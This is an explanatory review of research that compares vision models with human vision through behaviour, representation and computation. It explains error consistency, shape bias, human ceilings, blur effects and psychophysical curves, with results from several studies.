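# Comparing vision models with human vision by behaviour, representation and computation

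## Three ways a vision model can resemble human vision

A vision model is a computer program, now almost always an artificial neural network, that takes in an image and produces an output such as a label or a caption. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists compare these models with people partly because a model that sees as people do could stand in for them in tasks such as checking whether a chart is readable. Such a model might also help to explain human sight. Researchers often call the similarity "alignment", which here means measured likeness to human or other primate vision, not agreement with human values.

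A person and a vision model are each shown the same solid black silhouette and must choose one of sixteen names for it, from airplane to truck. Both choose "dog", but they may still differ in three ways. On harder silhouettes, they might get different images wrong. They might also differ in what they treat as similar to a dog, which could be wolves and foxes, or anything with four thin legs, including tables. Finally, they might reach the answer by different steps. For example, the person may take in the whole outline while the model relies on a short stretch of edge around the ears.

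Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on this task, using 80 silhouettes and the published answers of ten people. Thirty-four of the models named the silhouettes more accurately than the people did, but only four of those 34 failed on the same images as people to the extent that people failed on the same images as each other.

### The three levels

At the behavioural level, researchers compare the responses that people and models give to the same images. A response can be a label, a choice of the odd one out among three pictures, or a sequence of eye movements.

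At the representational level, researchers compare how people or brains and models represent the similarities between images. For example, a region of someone's brain might respond to a dog and a wolf in almost the same way, but to a dog and a truck very differently. If a model's internal activations show the same pattern of similarities and differences across hundreds of images, the model and the brain region match at this level, even if neither has labelled the images.

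The computational level concerns how a system turns an image into a response, including which parts of the image it uses, which changes it ignores, and how it combines pieces of evidence. Researchers can't observe these operations directly, so they infer them by altering the image or interfering with the system and seeing how this affects the response.

Two systems can produce the same behaviour through different computations. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, give the example of quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same output. Bubblesort repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are out of order, while quicksort splits the list around a chosen value and then sorts the pieces. Someone who saw only the sorted lists could not tell which program had run.

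### Marr's levels, and a clash over one word

Some readers will know a different set of three levels from cognitive science, which the neuroscientist David Marr set out in 1982. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains them with a cash register. The computational level is the problem the machine solves, which is addition. The algorithmic level covers how the machine encodes numbers (decimal, binary, Roman numerals) and the steps it follows, such as adding the units column first and carrying to the next column when the sum is too large. The implementational level is the physical device, whether gears or silicon.

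Marr used "computational" to describe the problem a system solves, but in the three-way division used here it refers to the operations the system performs, which Marr would have called algorithmic.

| Level as used here | What researchers compare | Nearest level in Marr's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Responses to the same images | Computational: what problem the system solves |
| Representational | Internal arrangement of images | Algorithmic: how the system encodes information |
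| Computational | Operations from image to response | Algorithmic: which steps the system takes |
| No counterpart | Neurons and chips | Implementational |

The match in the first row between Marr's computational level and behaviour is loose. He and colleagues note that brain scientists often study this level through behaviour, but two systems can share a goal, such as naming objects, and still make different mistakes. The last row has no counterpart because a program on a chip cannot match a brain in its physical material, and few people who compare the two expect it to. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, add that Marr's line between problem and algorithm blurred once computer vision came to rely on neural networks. Engineers choose the task and the data used to train a network, but they have to discover afterwards what procedure it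 has learned.

Other published schemes classify these resemblances differently. Muttenthaler and colleagues treat behaviour as a special case of representation, arguing that every response comes from an internal representation plus a mapping from that representation to an output. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, start from behaviour and add the requirement that a model's internal activity should resemble a brain's as closely as one brain's resembles another's. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) makes finer distinctions, between the visual strategies people use, their coarse judgements of similarity, which follow meaning, and their fine judgements of similarity, which follow appearance.

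*FoAViS* (Hassler, Henrich and colleagues, 2026), a paper on active vision, distinguishes architectural alignment (whether a model has a fovea, a spatial memory and separate cortical areas) from behavioural alignment with human gaze paths and from representational alignment. Its model, like the human eye, takes in fine detail only at the centre of its gaze and has to move that gaze around the image. Architectural alignment differs from computational alignment, because a model can share a part with the human visual system without using it to perform the same operation. The model had a roughly human fovea, yet people made consistently shorter eye movements than it did. Since "human alignment" can refer to any of these kinds, two papers that both report it may have measured quite different things.

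### Layers, training and families of models

A neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer contains many units, and each unit typically computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The units' outputs for an image are the layer's activations. These activations are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Two images are near each other in that layer when their points are close.

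The readout turns a model's activations into a response, and often the experimenter has to supply it. For the silhouettes, Athreya and Malladi built a prototype of each of the sixteen classes from a separate set of images, then gave every new silhouette the label of the nearest prototype. A different readout of the same activations could have produced different labels, so when the experimenter supplies the readout, the model's behavioural score depends partly on that choice.

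Two designs are common. A convolutional network, such as those in the ResNet family, slides small filters across the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets each patch draw information from all the others. In either design the weights usually start out random, and training adjusts them to reduce some measure of error. The choice of that measure gives the main training types:

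- In supervised training, people provide the labels. The standard collection is ImageNet, whose usual training set has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories.
- In self-supervised training there are no labels, and the network learns from the images alone, for example by filling in hidden patches or by producing matching outputs for different crops of one picture. DINOv2, from Meta, is a widely used example.
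- In image-text training, the network learns from pictures with captions. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million such pairs, moving each picture's representation towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions.

How a model is trained affects which human judgements it reproduces. Athreya and Malladi tested fifteen image encoders (networks that output activations and no text) on picking the odd one out of three items. DINOv2 agreed with people most often when the items were colours, and CLIP did when they were objects.

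Many current systems join a vision network to a language model and answer in words. The strongest of these, including OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, are closed, meaning that their developers do not release the weights. In the silhouette test, 23 of the 45 models were closed. Outsiders can compare these models' answers with people's, but they cannot make most representational comparisons or many computational ones because those require inspecting the models' activations.

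### The ventral stream and how researchers record from it

Most comparisons concern the human ventral stream, the chain of visual areas that supports object recognition. It runs from V1, at the back of the brain, through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT). Yuille and Kersten describe it as a hierarchy. Early neurons behave much like simple filters, each tuned to an edge or stripe of a certain orientation at a certain place. Later neurons respond to more specific patterns and are less sensitive to where in the image these appear. Convolutional networks descend from early neural networks that computer scientists modelled on this arrangement. That history partly explains the resemblance when a convolutional network has simple features in its early layers and complex ones later.

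Researchers usually record from the human visual system with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity by a few seconds, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each typically contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. fMRI is safe and covers the whole brain, but it combines signals from cells that may be doing different things, and it is far too slow to follow recognition as it happens.

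Electrodes are more precise in both space and time, recording the electrical impulses of single neurons or small groups to the millisecond. But implanting them requires surgery, so recordings from human visual cortex come mostly from patients who need the electrodes for medical reasons. Much of the detailed evidence comes from macaque monkeys instead.

Two findings support using monkey data to study how people recognise objects. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues, who showed the same pictures of objects to monkeys with electrodes in IT and to people in an fMRI scanner. Individual electrodes can't be matched to individual voxels, so the experimenters tabulated how differently each species' IT responded to every pair of pictures, and then correlated the two tables. The tables agreed, which suggests that IT arranges objects in a similar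 way in both species. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) cites a 2015 study in which Najib Majaj and colleagues reported that simple weighted sums of firing rates in monkey IT accurately predict how well people recognise objects. The findings are weaker evidence about tasks that depend on language or human knowledge, and weaker still about whether the two species take the same steps.

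### Why every score needs a ceiling

People do not agree perfectly with one another, and a person's brain responds somewhat differently each time it sees the same picture. Even the best possible model would therefore fall short of a perfect score. For this reason, researchers compare a model's score with a ceiling, which is the score that people or brains reach when compared with one another.

Athreya and Malladi measured error consistency on silhouettes, which is how much two observers fail on the same images beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. It is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Pairs of people averaged 0.489. A model that scored 0.45 with people would therefore share their errors almost as much as they share each other's, even though its score is well below 1. Individual pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, so the average summarises people who differ a good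 deal.

Brain data allow more than one defensible ceiling on a model's score. Showing one person the same stimuli repeatedly reveals how much of the signal is reliable. Comparing different people gives a lower ceiling, because it reflects real differences between brains as well as noise. Feather and colleagues complain that papers often report the brain-to-brain ceiling only in the supplement, which makes models seem further from matching the brain than they are.

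Even the brain-to-brain figure depends on the method. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) used fMRI recordings from ten people who watched short video clips, and compared each person both with every other individual and with the average of the other nine. Averaging removes much of the noise, so the second method gives a substantially higher ceiling. When the team used model activations to predict brain responses, the best models reached or passed the pairwise ceiling. This does not mean that a model is more like a brain than another brain is, because a single person's scan is a noisy predictor and a model's activations carry no scanner noise. Höfling and colleagues suggest that the higher ceiling may be the more meaningful target, and using it also reduces the risk of declaring a benchmark solved too early.

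### Predicting responses and explaining vision

The evidence a model needs depends on what the model is for. Someone who wants a predictive tool needs to know that it predicts accurately on new images of the kind it will be used on. For example, a company that screens chart designs with a model cares whether the model groups coloured marks as the charts' readers do, and is less concerned with why. Höfling and colleagues accept that the usual alignment scores may be enough to identify such tools.

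An explanation of human vision has to meet a harder standard, because many different mechanisms can yield the same predictions. Höfling and colleagues illustrate this with V1. Features grow more complex along the visual hierarchy, so a simple weighted sum of a good V1 model's features should not predict higher areas as well as it predicts V1. In their tests, the V-JEPA family of video networks, which were among the top-scoring models, predicted V1 and higher areas about equally well. Such a network may contain enough varied features to fit almost any visual area. That is useful in a tool, but it gives reason to doubt that the network works as V1 does.

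*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), from the University of Tokyo, found that trained networks and untrained networks with random weights sometimes predict human brain responses about equally well. The two kinds of network captured different components of the response, but the overall score did not reflect this difference. A good prediction score therefore cannot by itself show that a network has acquired anything like human vision through training.

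The same difficulty affects behaviour. Networks can predict with good accuracy how authentic an image will look to people, and software can then map the regions that drove each prediction. According to *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), such a map can be read as an account of what people were looking at only if networks that predict the judgements also produce similar maps. If the maps differ, the human judgements are not enough to determine which map, if any, describes people. Similar maps would not be enough either, since several networks could share a strategy that no person uses. To support an explanation, researchers need experiments that change the image in a controlled way or intervene inside the system, so that the rival mechanisms predict different results.

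## Behaviour: comparing answers and errors image by image

A person and a model that each name 80 of 100 pictures correctly have the same accuracy, but they may fail on the same 20 pictures or on two quite different sets of 20. Researchers tell these cases apart by comparing answers image by image. This approach goes back to the psychologist David Green, who argued in 1964 that a theory of perception should predict a person's response to each stimulus, not just an average over many stimuli or many people. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) applied his idea to neural networks.

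### How a comparison works

People and modern networks both name ordinary photographs almost perfectly, which leaves few errors to compare, so experimenters blur the images, add noise or reduce the objects to outlines. Experimenters also need to check that the errors are genuine. In *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026) re-examined 788 undistorted photographs that at least one person had misnamed in earlier experiments. At least 74 had ambiguous labels, so the person's answer may have been as good as the official one.

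The person and the model must then answer the same question. A network trained on ImageNet chooses among 1,000 labels, many of them dog breeds that most people can't tell apart. Experimenters usually offer people sixteen everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, and convert the network's output to the same sixteen. They average the network's probabilities for all the ImageNet labels in each category, then take the category with the highest average. With CLIP, they compare the activations for the image with those for each category name. A system that answers in words gets the list of options in its instructions, and a program picks out the first option mentioned in the answer. Athreya and Malladi left out answers that their program could not interpret, including one model's answers for six of the 80 silhouettes.

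Collecting the human answers takes the most care. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) seated each person in a dark room, 107 centimetres from a calibrated screen. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, about as long as the eye rests on one point, and was followed by a burst of patterned noise, known as a mask. The mask interrupts further processing of the image, which makes the comparison fairer with networks that process an image in a single pass from input to output. The team tested a few people on many trials in the laboratory because they could not have controlled the screens, viewing distance and attention of a large online crowd. They also had to show every person the same images. In an earlier data set, different people had seen different images, which was enough for measuring accuracy but not for comparing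 individual errors.

The last step is to score the paired answers and to put pairs of people through the same calculation, which gives the ceiling.

### Accuracy on distorted images, and shape bias

The 2021 study became a public benchmark, model-vs-human, which researchers still use. It contains 85,120 trials from 90 people on 17 sets of images. Five sets change an image's style or content: sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, photographs repainted in the style of a painting, and images whose shape and texture conflict. The other twelve apply distortions such as noise, low contrast or rotation, most of them at several strengths.

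Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models on distorted images and found that the best now matched or beat people on most of the image sets. Earlier networks had been much less accurate than people. The amount of training data made the largest difference. Networks of a standard design did far better when trained on 14 million to 940 million images than when trained on ImageNet's roughly one million. Self-supervised training made little difference by itself. In adversarial training, a network learns from images with tiny alterations chosen to mislead it. This made networks rely more on shape but also made them more fragile, and turning an image by 90 degrees halved their accuracy. People had only 200 milliseconds to look at each image and might have scored higher with more time, so the results show only that models had caught up with people's accuracy at a glance.

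Shape bias measures how often a person or model identifies an object by its shape rather than its texture when the two conflict. The experimenter uses software to give one object the surface of another, for example by filling a cat's outline with elephant skin. "Cat" then counts as a shape answer and "elephant" as a texture answer. Shape bias is the fraction of these two kinds of answers that match the shape. People score about 0.96, while standard networks trained on ImageNet tend to choose the texture.

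The calculation excludes any answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture, such as "truck". Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, warn that a model can therefore have a high shape bias while misclassifying most of the images. On the test's 1,200 images, a model that gave 96 shape answers, 4 texture answers and 1,100 nonsensical ones would match the human score of 0.96.

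Neither accuracy nor shape bias reveals whether a model fails on the same images as people.

### Error consistency

Error consistency, the measure of shared mistakes from the silhouette test, is written κ (kappa). It depends only on whether each answer was right or wrong. Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong, and the observed agreement is the proportion of images on which they agree.

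Some agreement is bound to occur by luck. Suppose that the first observer is right on a proportion p₁ of the images and the second on a proportion p₂, and that their errors are unrelated. They will both be right on p₁ × p₂ of the images and both wrong on (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂). The sum is the expected agreement. Kappa divides the agreement beyond this level by the most that there could have been:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

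If a person and a model are each right on 80 of 100 images, the agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they share ten errors, each is also wrong alone on ten other images, which leaves 70 images that both get right. They therefore agree on 80 images, and κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If they share only four errors, they agree on 68 images, the number expected by chance, so κ is 0.

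| Both wrong | Only the person wrong | Only the model wrong | Both right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 0.80 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) give κ a more intuitive meaning using a hypothetical model that copies a person's result, right or wrong, on some fraction of the images and responds independently on the rest. If the model and the person are equally accurate, κ equals the fraction copied. A κ of 0.375 therefore represents as much overlap as copying the person's result on three images in eight.

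When the two accuracies differ, κ is harder to interpret. Suppose the person is still right on 80 images but the model is right on 95. Even if the person missed all five images that the model missed, κ would be only about 0.35. If the model made no mistakes, κ would be 0 regardless of what the person did. A very accurate model can get a low κ because it has too few errors to share. People tend to be closer to one another in accuracy than to the models, and this alone gives pairs of people an advantage over pairs of a person and a model.

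### How certain is κ?

In their 2025 paper, Klein and colleagues also measured how much κ varies by chance. They used the bootstrap, which thousands of times draws a new set of trials at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates κ. The spread of the results indicates how much κ might have differed with another sample of images. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, roughly the size of the gap between people and models in the 2021 benchmark.

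When Klein and colleagues applied the method to the benchmark itself, which averages over thousands of trials, they still found that people agreed with one another more than any model agreed with people. The ranking of models was less certain, because every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. On average, about 94% of pairs of models kept their original order when the data were resampled, so the broad order was stable, though close neighbours could swap places. The team found the same problem in Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their similarity to primate brains and behaviour. A version of CLIP came first on its measure of error consistency with people, but any of the top ten could have been second.

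They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with an accuracy of around 75% and no higher than 90%. Near-perfect accuracy makes κ unstable. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann give the example of two observers who are both right on 96 images, both wrong on one, and split on two. The observers' κ is 0.49, but one more image that both get wrong raises it to 0.66.

The score also depends on the set of images, as well as on the pair of observers. In the same 2026 paper, Klein and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with a CLIP vision transformer on undistorted photographs. Kappa was 0.67 on ImageNet's validation images, which are set aside for testing, but 0.0 on images from its training set. The ResNet had learned from those training images and their labels, and this may have changed which ones it got wrong. The difference largely disappeared with strong noise or blur.

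### What the early comparisons found

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann first applied κ to networks in 2020. On images with conflicting shape and texture, κ averaged 0.331 between pairs of people but was only 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people. AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, scored 0.080 with people, so the gains in accuracy since then had not brought networks' errors closer to people's. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that its designers had modelled on the ventral stream, led Brain-Score at the time, yet it scored 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues repeatedly found that networks of very different designs failed on the same images as one another more consistently than people did.

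On five of the 2021 benchmark's sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images and conflicting cues), more accurate models also made more human-like errors, and models trained on very large data sets came closest to people. On sketches, some of these models shared more errors with people than with standard networks. On the other twelve sets, κ did not improve with accuracy, and a large gap between models and people remained.

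Geirhos and colleagues investigated why CLIP did well. The combination of caption training and a vision transformer seemed to matter, because CLIP's caption training gave good results with a vision transformer but poor ones with a ResNet. The data set was not the whole explanation, since Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, was very accurate but had a low κ. Better labels did not explain it either, since a ResNet-50 trained on labels from CLIP was no more robust than a normal one. The team also suggested that most networks agree with one another because networks trained on similar images learn the same shortcuts, meaning cues that happen to predict the label in those images but fail elsewhere. In support of this, two copies of one network trained on different images shared fewer errors than two different networks trained on the same images.

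### Current models: accurate, occasionally human-like

In August 2026, Athreya and Malladi published the most extensive recent comparison, whose silhouette test opened the previous section. People named 72% of the silhouettes correctly. Thirty-four models were more accurate than that, but only four of them also reached the human ceiling for κ: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-Pro. The other thirty had a median κ of 78% of the ceiling. In 37% of all pairs of models, the more accurate model had the lower κ.

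Silhouettes were one of four tasks. In a second, models saw three coloured marks of the kind used in charts and had to pick the odd one out, and Athreya and Malladi compared their choices with those of twenty people. In a third, models counted the differently coloured groups of points in a scatterplot. The fourth was an odd-one-out task with photographs of objects. This selection shows how unevenly the models performed:

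| | Silhouettes: accuracy | Silhouettes: κ with people | Colours: agreement with people | Counting: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.72 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
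| CLIP | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| DINOv2 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| BEiT | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.93 |

How human-like a model is on one task is a poor guide to how human-like it is on another. Across pairs of tasks, the correlation between the models' rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most human-like errors on silhouettes but agreed with people on only about half of the colour choices, where always giving the same numbered answer would have scored 0.35. BEiT, a self-supervised network, was the worst of all 45 models at naming silhouettes but the best at counting colours. It had an advantage in counting over the models that answer in words, because the experimenters fitted a readout for it on other scatterplots.

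The counting scores don't measure how similar models are to people, because no one has published people's answers to these scatterplots. The experimenters could only check whether models began to fail where people are thought to, somewhere between six and twelve colours, and no family of models did so consistently.

Claude Opus 4.6's κ of 0.59 is above the human ceiling but within the range of individual people. The ceiling is an average over pairs of people, whereas Athreya and Malladi scored each model against all ten people together. When they scored each person against the other nine, the average was 0.487, almost the same as the ceiling, and the person who agreed most with the others reached 0.616.

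The test used only 80 silhouettes, far fewer than the thousand trials that Klein and colleagues recommend. The finding that most models fall short of people rests on thirty models and is fairly secure. The order of the leading models and the apparent drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 are uncertain. The newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the results do not cover the models that have replaced them.

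### Blurred images and generative classifiers

Most classifiers are discriminative: they learn to map an image directly to the probability of each label. A generative classifier instead learns what images of each kind look like and picks the label that best accounts for a given image. Some neuroscientists think that human vision works partly this way, by testing guesses about the world against the incoming signal. Priyank Jaini and colleagues therefore caused some excitement in 2023 when they turned Imagen, Google's image generator, into a classifier. It made the most human-like errors of any model up to then on the model-vs-human benchmark, with a κ of 0.31, and had a shape bias of 0.99.

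Before classifying an image, Imagen shrinks it from 224 × 224 pixels to 64 × 64, which removes fine detail. Wolff and colleagues noticed this step, which others had overlooked, and tested how much it mattered. They shrank the input of OpenCLIP, a discriminative model and an open version of CLIP, in the same way. They also tried blurring the input instead, and did not retrain the network for either test.

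| | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, images blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

With blurred images, OpenCLIP overtook Imagen on κ and halved the remaining distance to the human ceiling. Moderate blurring also raised κ for almost every other model the team tried, but κ fell again with stronger blurring. The team then optimised a filter to maximise κ, and this filter also kept mainly the coarse structure of the image. It reached a κ of 0.38, although the team designed and tested it on the same images.

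Wolff and colleagues explain the effect by the limits of human sight. Earlier tests had given models detail that the people in the experiment could not use. The optics of the eye blur an image slightly, and early visual processing reduces fine detail further, especially when the image appears only briefly. The contrast sensitivity function describes this loss by giving the faintest stripes a person can detect at each stripe width. The blur that produced the highest κ was close to the one that best fits this function at 200 milliseconds. Using the function itself as the filter gave a κ of 0.365.

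Part of the gain may simply come from matching human accuracy. Blurring lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 0.78 to 0.72, exactly the human level, and two observers can reach a higher κ when their accuracies match. Wolff and colleagues regard this as a real trade-off between accuracy and κ. They calculated that the highest κ any set of answers could achieve on the benchmark is 0.674, at an accuracy of 0.67. The limit falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%, because a model that recognises images people can't will inevitably make different mistakes from theirs.

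The experiment shows that a discriminative model can match Imagen without any generative training. Generative training could still have an effect, but this comparison can't isolate it because Imagen and OpenCLIP also differ in design and data. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) kept the design and data the same and changed only the training objective. They used joint energy-based models, in which one network learns both to label images and to estimate how probable an image is. A setting called α controls the mixture, from 0 for purely discriminative training to 1 for purely generative training.

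They trained models at eleven values of α and compared them with people on six benchmarks, including judgements of how glossy a surface looks and the spread of labels that people give to ambiguous pictures. A mixture always matched people most closely, but the best value of α ranged from about 0.3 for relying on the same parts of an image as people to about 0.8 for reproducing the spread of labels. Error consistency was highest near the middle of the range, but still lower than that of the image generators Imagen and Stable Diffusion.

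The evidence on shape bias is weaker than the headline suggests. Shape bias kept rising with the generative share of training, to nearly 0.7, with no clear peak in the middle. Chang Ortega and colleagues describe the purely generative model's score as unreliable because that model never learned to categorise, so there is no dependable measurement at that end of the scale.

The two studies are compatible. Wolff and colleagues show that Imagen's lead is poor evidence for generative vision, because blurring produces as large an effect. Chang Ortega and colleagues show that some generative training still helps when other things are equal. Both blurring and generative training may work by reducing a network's dependence on fine texture. When the second team adjusted images to make them more probable according to a partly generative network, fine texture faded while the overall shape remained.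 Testing this explanation would require an experiment that varied blurring and generative training together.

### When the differences arise

Activity in networks predicts activity in the primate visual system quite well, yet the same networks make errors unlike those people make. One possible explanation is that networks are good models of the first sweep of signals through the ventral stream, and that people's answers diverge later, as feedback, memory and reasoning begin to contribute. If so, people should make more network-like errors when they have less time.

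Klein, Brendel and Wichmann tested this prediction in the 2026 timing study. They showed noisy, blurred and undistorted photographs for six durations between 8 and 267 milliseconds, each followed by a mask. People had to tap one of eight categories on a touchscreen within 800 milliseconds, and each person completed 5,760 trials. The team then calculated κ between people and ten networks at each duration.

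At 8 milliseconds people were guessing and κ was near zero. At 17 milliseconds they were already right about 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. From there κ between people and networks rose with viewing time and levelled off at no more than about 0.4, without the predicted peak at short durations. The missing peak would not be conclusive by itself, because random guesses lower κ at the shortest durations. But at 17 milliseconds people were already more consistent with one another than with the networks, which guessing can't explain.

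Klein and colleagues conclude that the differences arise early in visual processing. The blurring result supports this, since it concerns what happens to an image before it reaches the cortex. However, the timing does not entirely rule out feedback, because the team estimates that up to 200 milliseconds remained for it after allowing for the signal to reach IT and for the hand to move. All ten networks also came from the 2021 benchmark, so the experiment provides little evidence about current systems.

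### Which wrong answer?

Kappa treats all wrong answers alike, so if a person calls a cat "dog" and a model calls it "truck", the two count as agreeing. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) examines which wrong answers observers give, especially confusions that run mainly one way. An observer might call 12% of bears "dog" but only 3% of dogs "bear", a directional difference of 9 percentage points.

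They calculated this difference for all 120 pairs of the sixteen categories, using about 83,000 human trials on twelve kinds of distorted image. People's confusions were lopsided for 71% of the pairs, but only by an average of 4 points, while networks' confusions were lopsided for 54% of pairs, by an average of 14 points. When a network fails, it tends to give the same few wrong answers. These answers change with the type of distortion, so the network isn't just defaulting to one label.

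Some networks trained on distorted images matched people in overall lopsidedness, but theirs came from small differences spread over few pairs. Caglar and colleagues also examined the models with the highest error consistency in the 2021 benchmark, including CLIP, and found that their confusions were no more like people's in this respect, so a model can fail on the same images as people and still give different wrong answers.

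The size of the differences is firmer evidence than the number of lopsided pairs. The team counted a pair as lopsided if the two percentages differed at all, and such differences turn up more often in larger collections of errors. Individual people did have fewer lopsided pairs than people taken together. The average difference, which is less affected by the number of errors, was between 2 and 4 percentage points for every individual, compared with 12 to 15 for standard networks.

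Caglar and colleagues also asked whether the pattern of confusions affects how well a system copes with worsening images. It did in simulations, where many slight biases preserved more information about what an image contained than a few strong ones, even at the same accuracy. In the data from people and networks, however, most of the relationship disappeared once the team took accuracy into account.

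### What matching errors cannot show

Even a model with human accuracy, a κ at the ceiling and the same confusions might work differently from a person, because some images can be hard for any observer. For instance, the object may be cut off at the edge, or its outline may resemble that of something else. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues described similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two systems share a strategy.

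Their claim that similar errors are necessary also needs care. OpenCLIP's κ rose from 0.28 to 0.37 when Wolff and colleagues blurred its input without changing its weights. A low κ may therefore reflect the input rather than how the network processes it. Lapses of attention and differences in accuracy also reduce κ.

Kappa also doesn't show how either observer gets an answer right. In the worked example with ten shared errors, the person and the model were both right on 70 of the 100 images, and κ would be the same whether or not they used the same evidence to get those images right. Collecting more images of the same kind would make κ more precise but wouldn't show what evidence they used. To test whether a model joins separate pieces of edge into an outline, as people do, an experimenter has to change the spacing or direction of the pieces, keep everything else fixed, and see whose answers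 change.

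## Behaviour: experiments that vary one visual property

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how perception changes as a stimulus changes. A typical experiment alters one property of an image in steps, keeps everything else as constant as possible, and records people's answers at each step. The property could be the contrast of a striped patch, the number of fragments left in an outline, or how far a picture of a duck has turned into a rabbit. Plotting people's answers against the property gives one curve, and running the same test on a model gives another.

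### What a curve can test

Experimenters compare curves on three features. The threshold is the level of the property at which responses reach a chosen criterion, such as half the answers being "rabbit". The slope is how quickly the answers change around that level. The shape includes whether the curve keeps rising, flattens or dips. A model may match people on one feature but not the others.

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues contrast controlled experiments that vary one property with what they call prediction-based experiments. A prediction-based experiment gives a model one overall score for predicting responses to images that differ in colour, size, texture, pose and much else. The score doesn't show which of these properties the predictions depend on.

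One of their examples is a 2018 study of silhouettes by Baker and colleagues. In one condition, the experimenters roughened the outline of an object such as a camel, which changed the local details but preserved the overall shape. In another, they rearranged the object's parts, which changed the overall shape but preserved local details. Networks did better on the rearranged silhouettes, while people did better on the roughened ones. Suppose that people scored 80% on the roughened silhouettes and 40% on the rearranged ones, and a network scored the reverse. Both would average 60%. Error consistency would show that they made mistakes on different images, but only comparing the conditions would show that people depend on the overall shape and the network on local details.

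Averaging results across conditions can discard information about the effect of each property. The 2021 benchmark of distorted images varied one property at a time, but Bowers and colleagues point out that Brain-Score averaged a model's results over all those conditions.

### From duck to rabbit

Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, based their experiment on an old puzzle picture that can look like either a duck or a rabbit. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator that turns a written description into numbers and makes a picture from them. By blending the numbers for "a duck" with those for "a rabbit", they could make pictures anywhere between the two. The mixing level, α, runs from 0 (pure duck) to 1 (pure rabbit).

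The team made 300 pictures at five levels of α from 0.3 to 0.7. They also varied the guidance scale, a setting that controls how strictly the generator follows its description. Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and chose "duck" or "rabbit". Eight networks trained on ImageNet judged the same pictures. For each observer, Hu and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve:

P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α − PSE)))

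PSE stands for point of subjective equality, the mixing level at which the observer is equally likely to give either answer. β controls how steep the curve is. The full version also allows for lapses, meaning occasional wrong answers even to clear pictures. At a middling guidance scale of 7.5, some of the results were:

| | Switches to "rabbit" at α = | Slope at that point |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.480 | 6.4 |
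| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 0.455 | 8.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.419 | 7.9 |
| AlexNet | 0.418 | 7.2 |
| CORnet-S | 0.399 | 7.2 |

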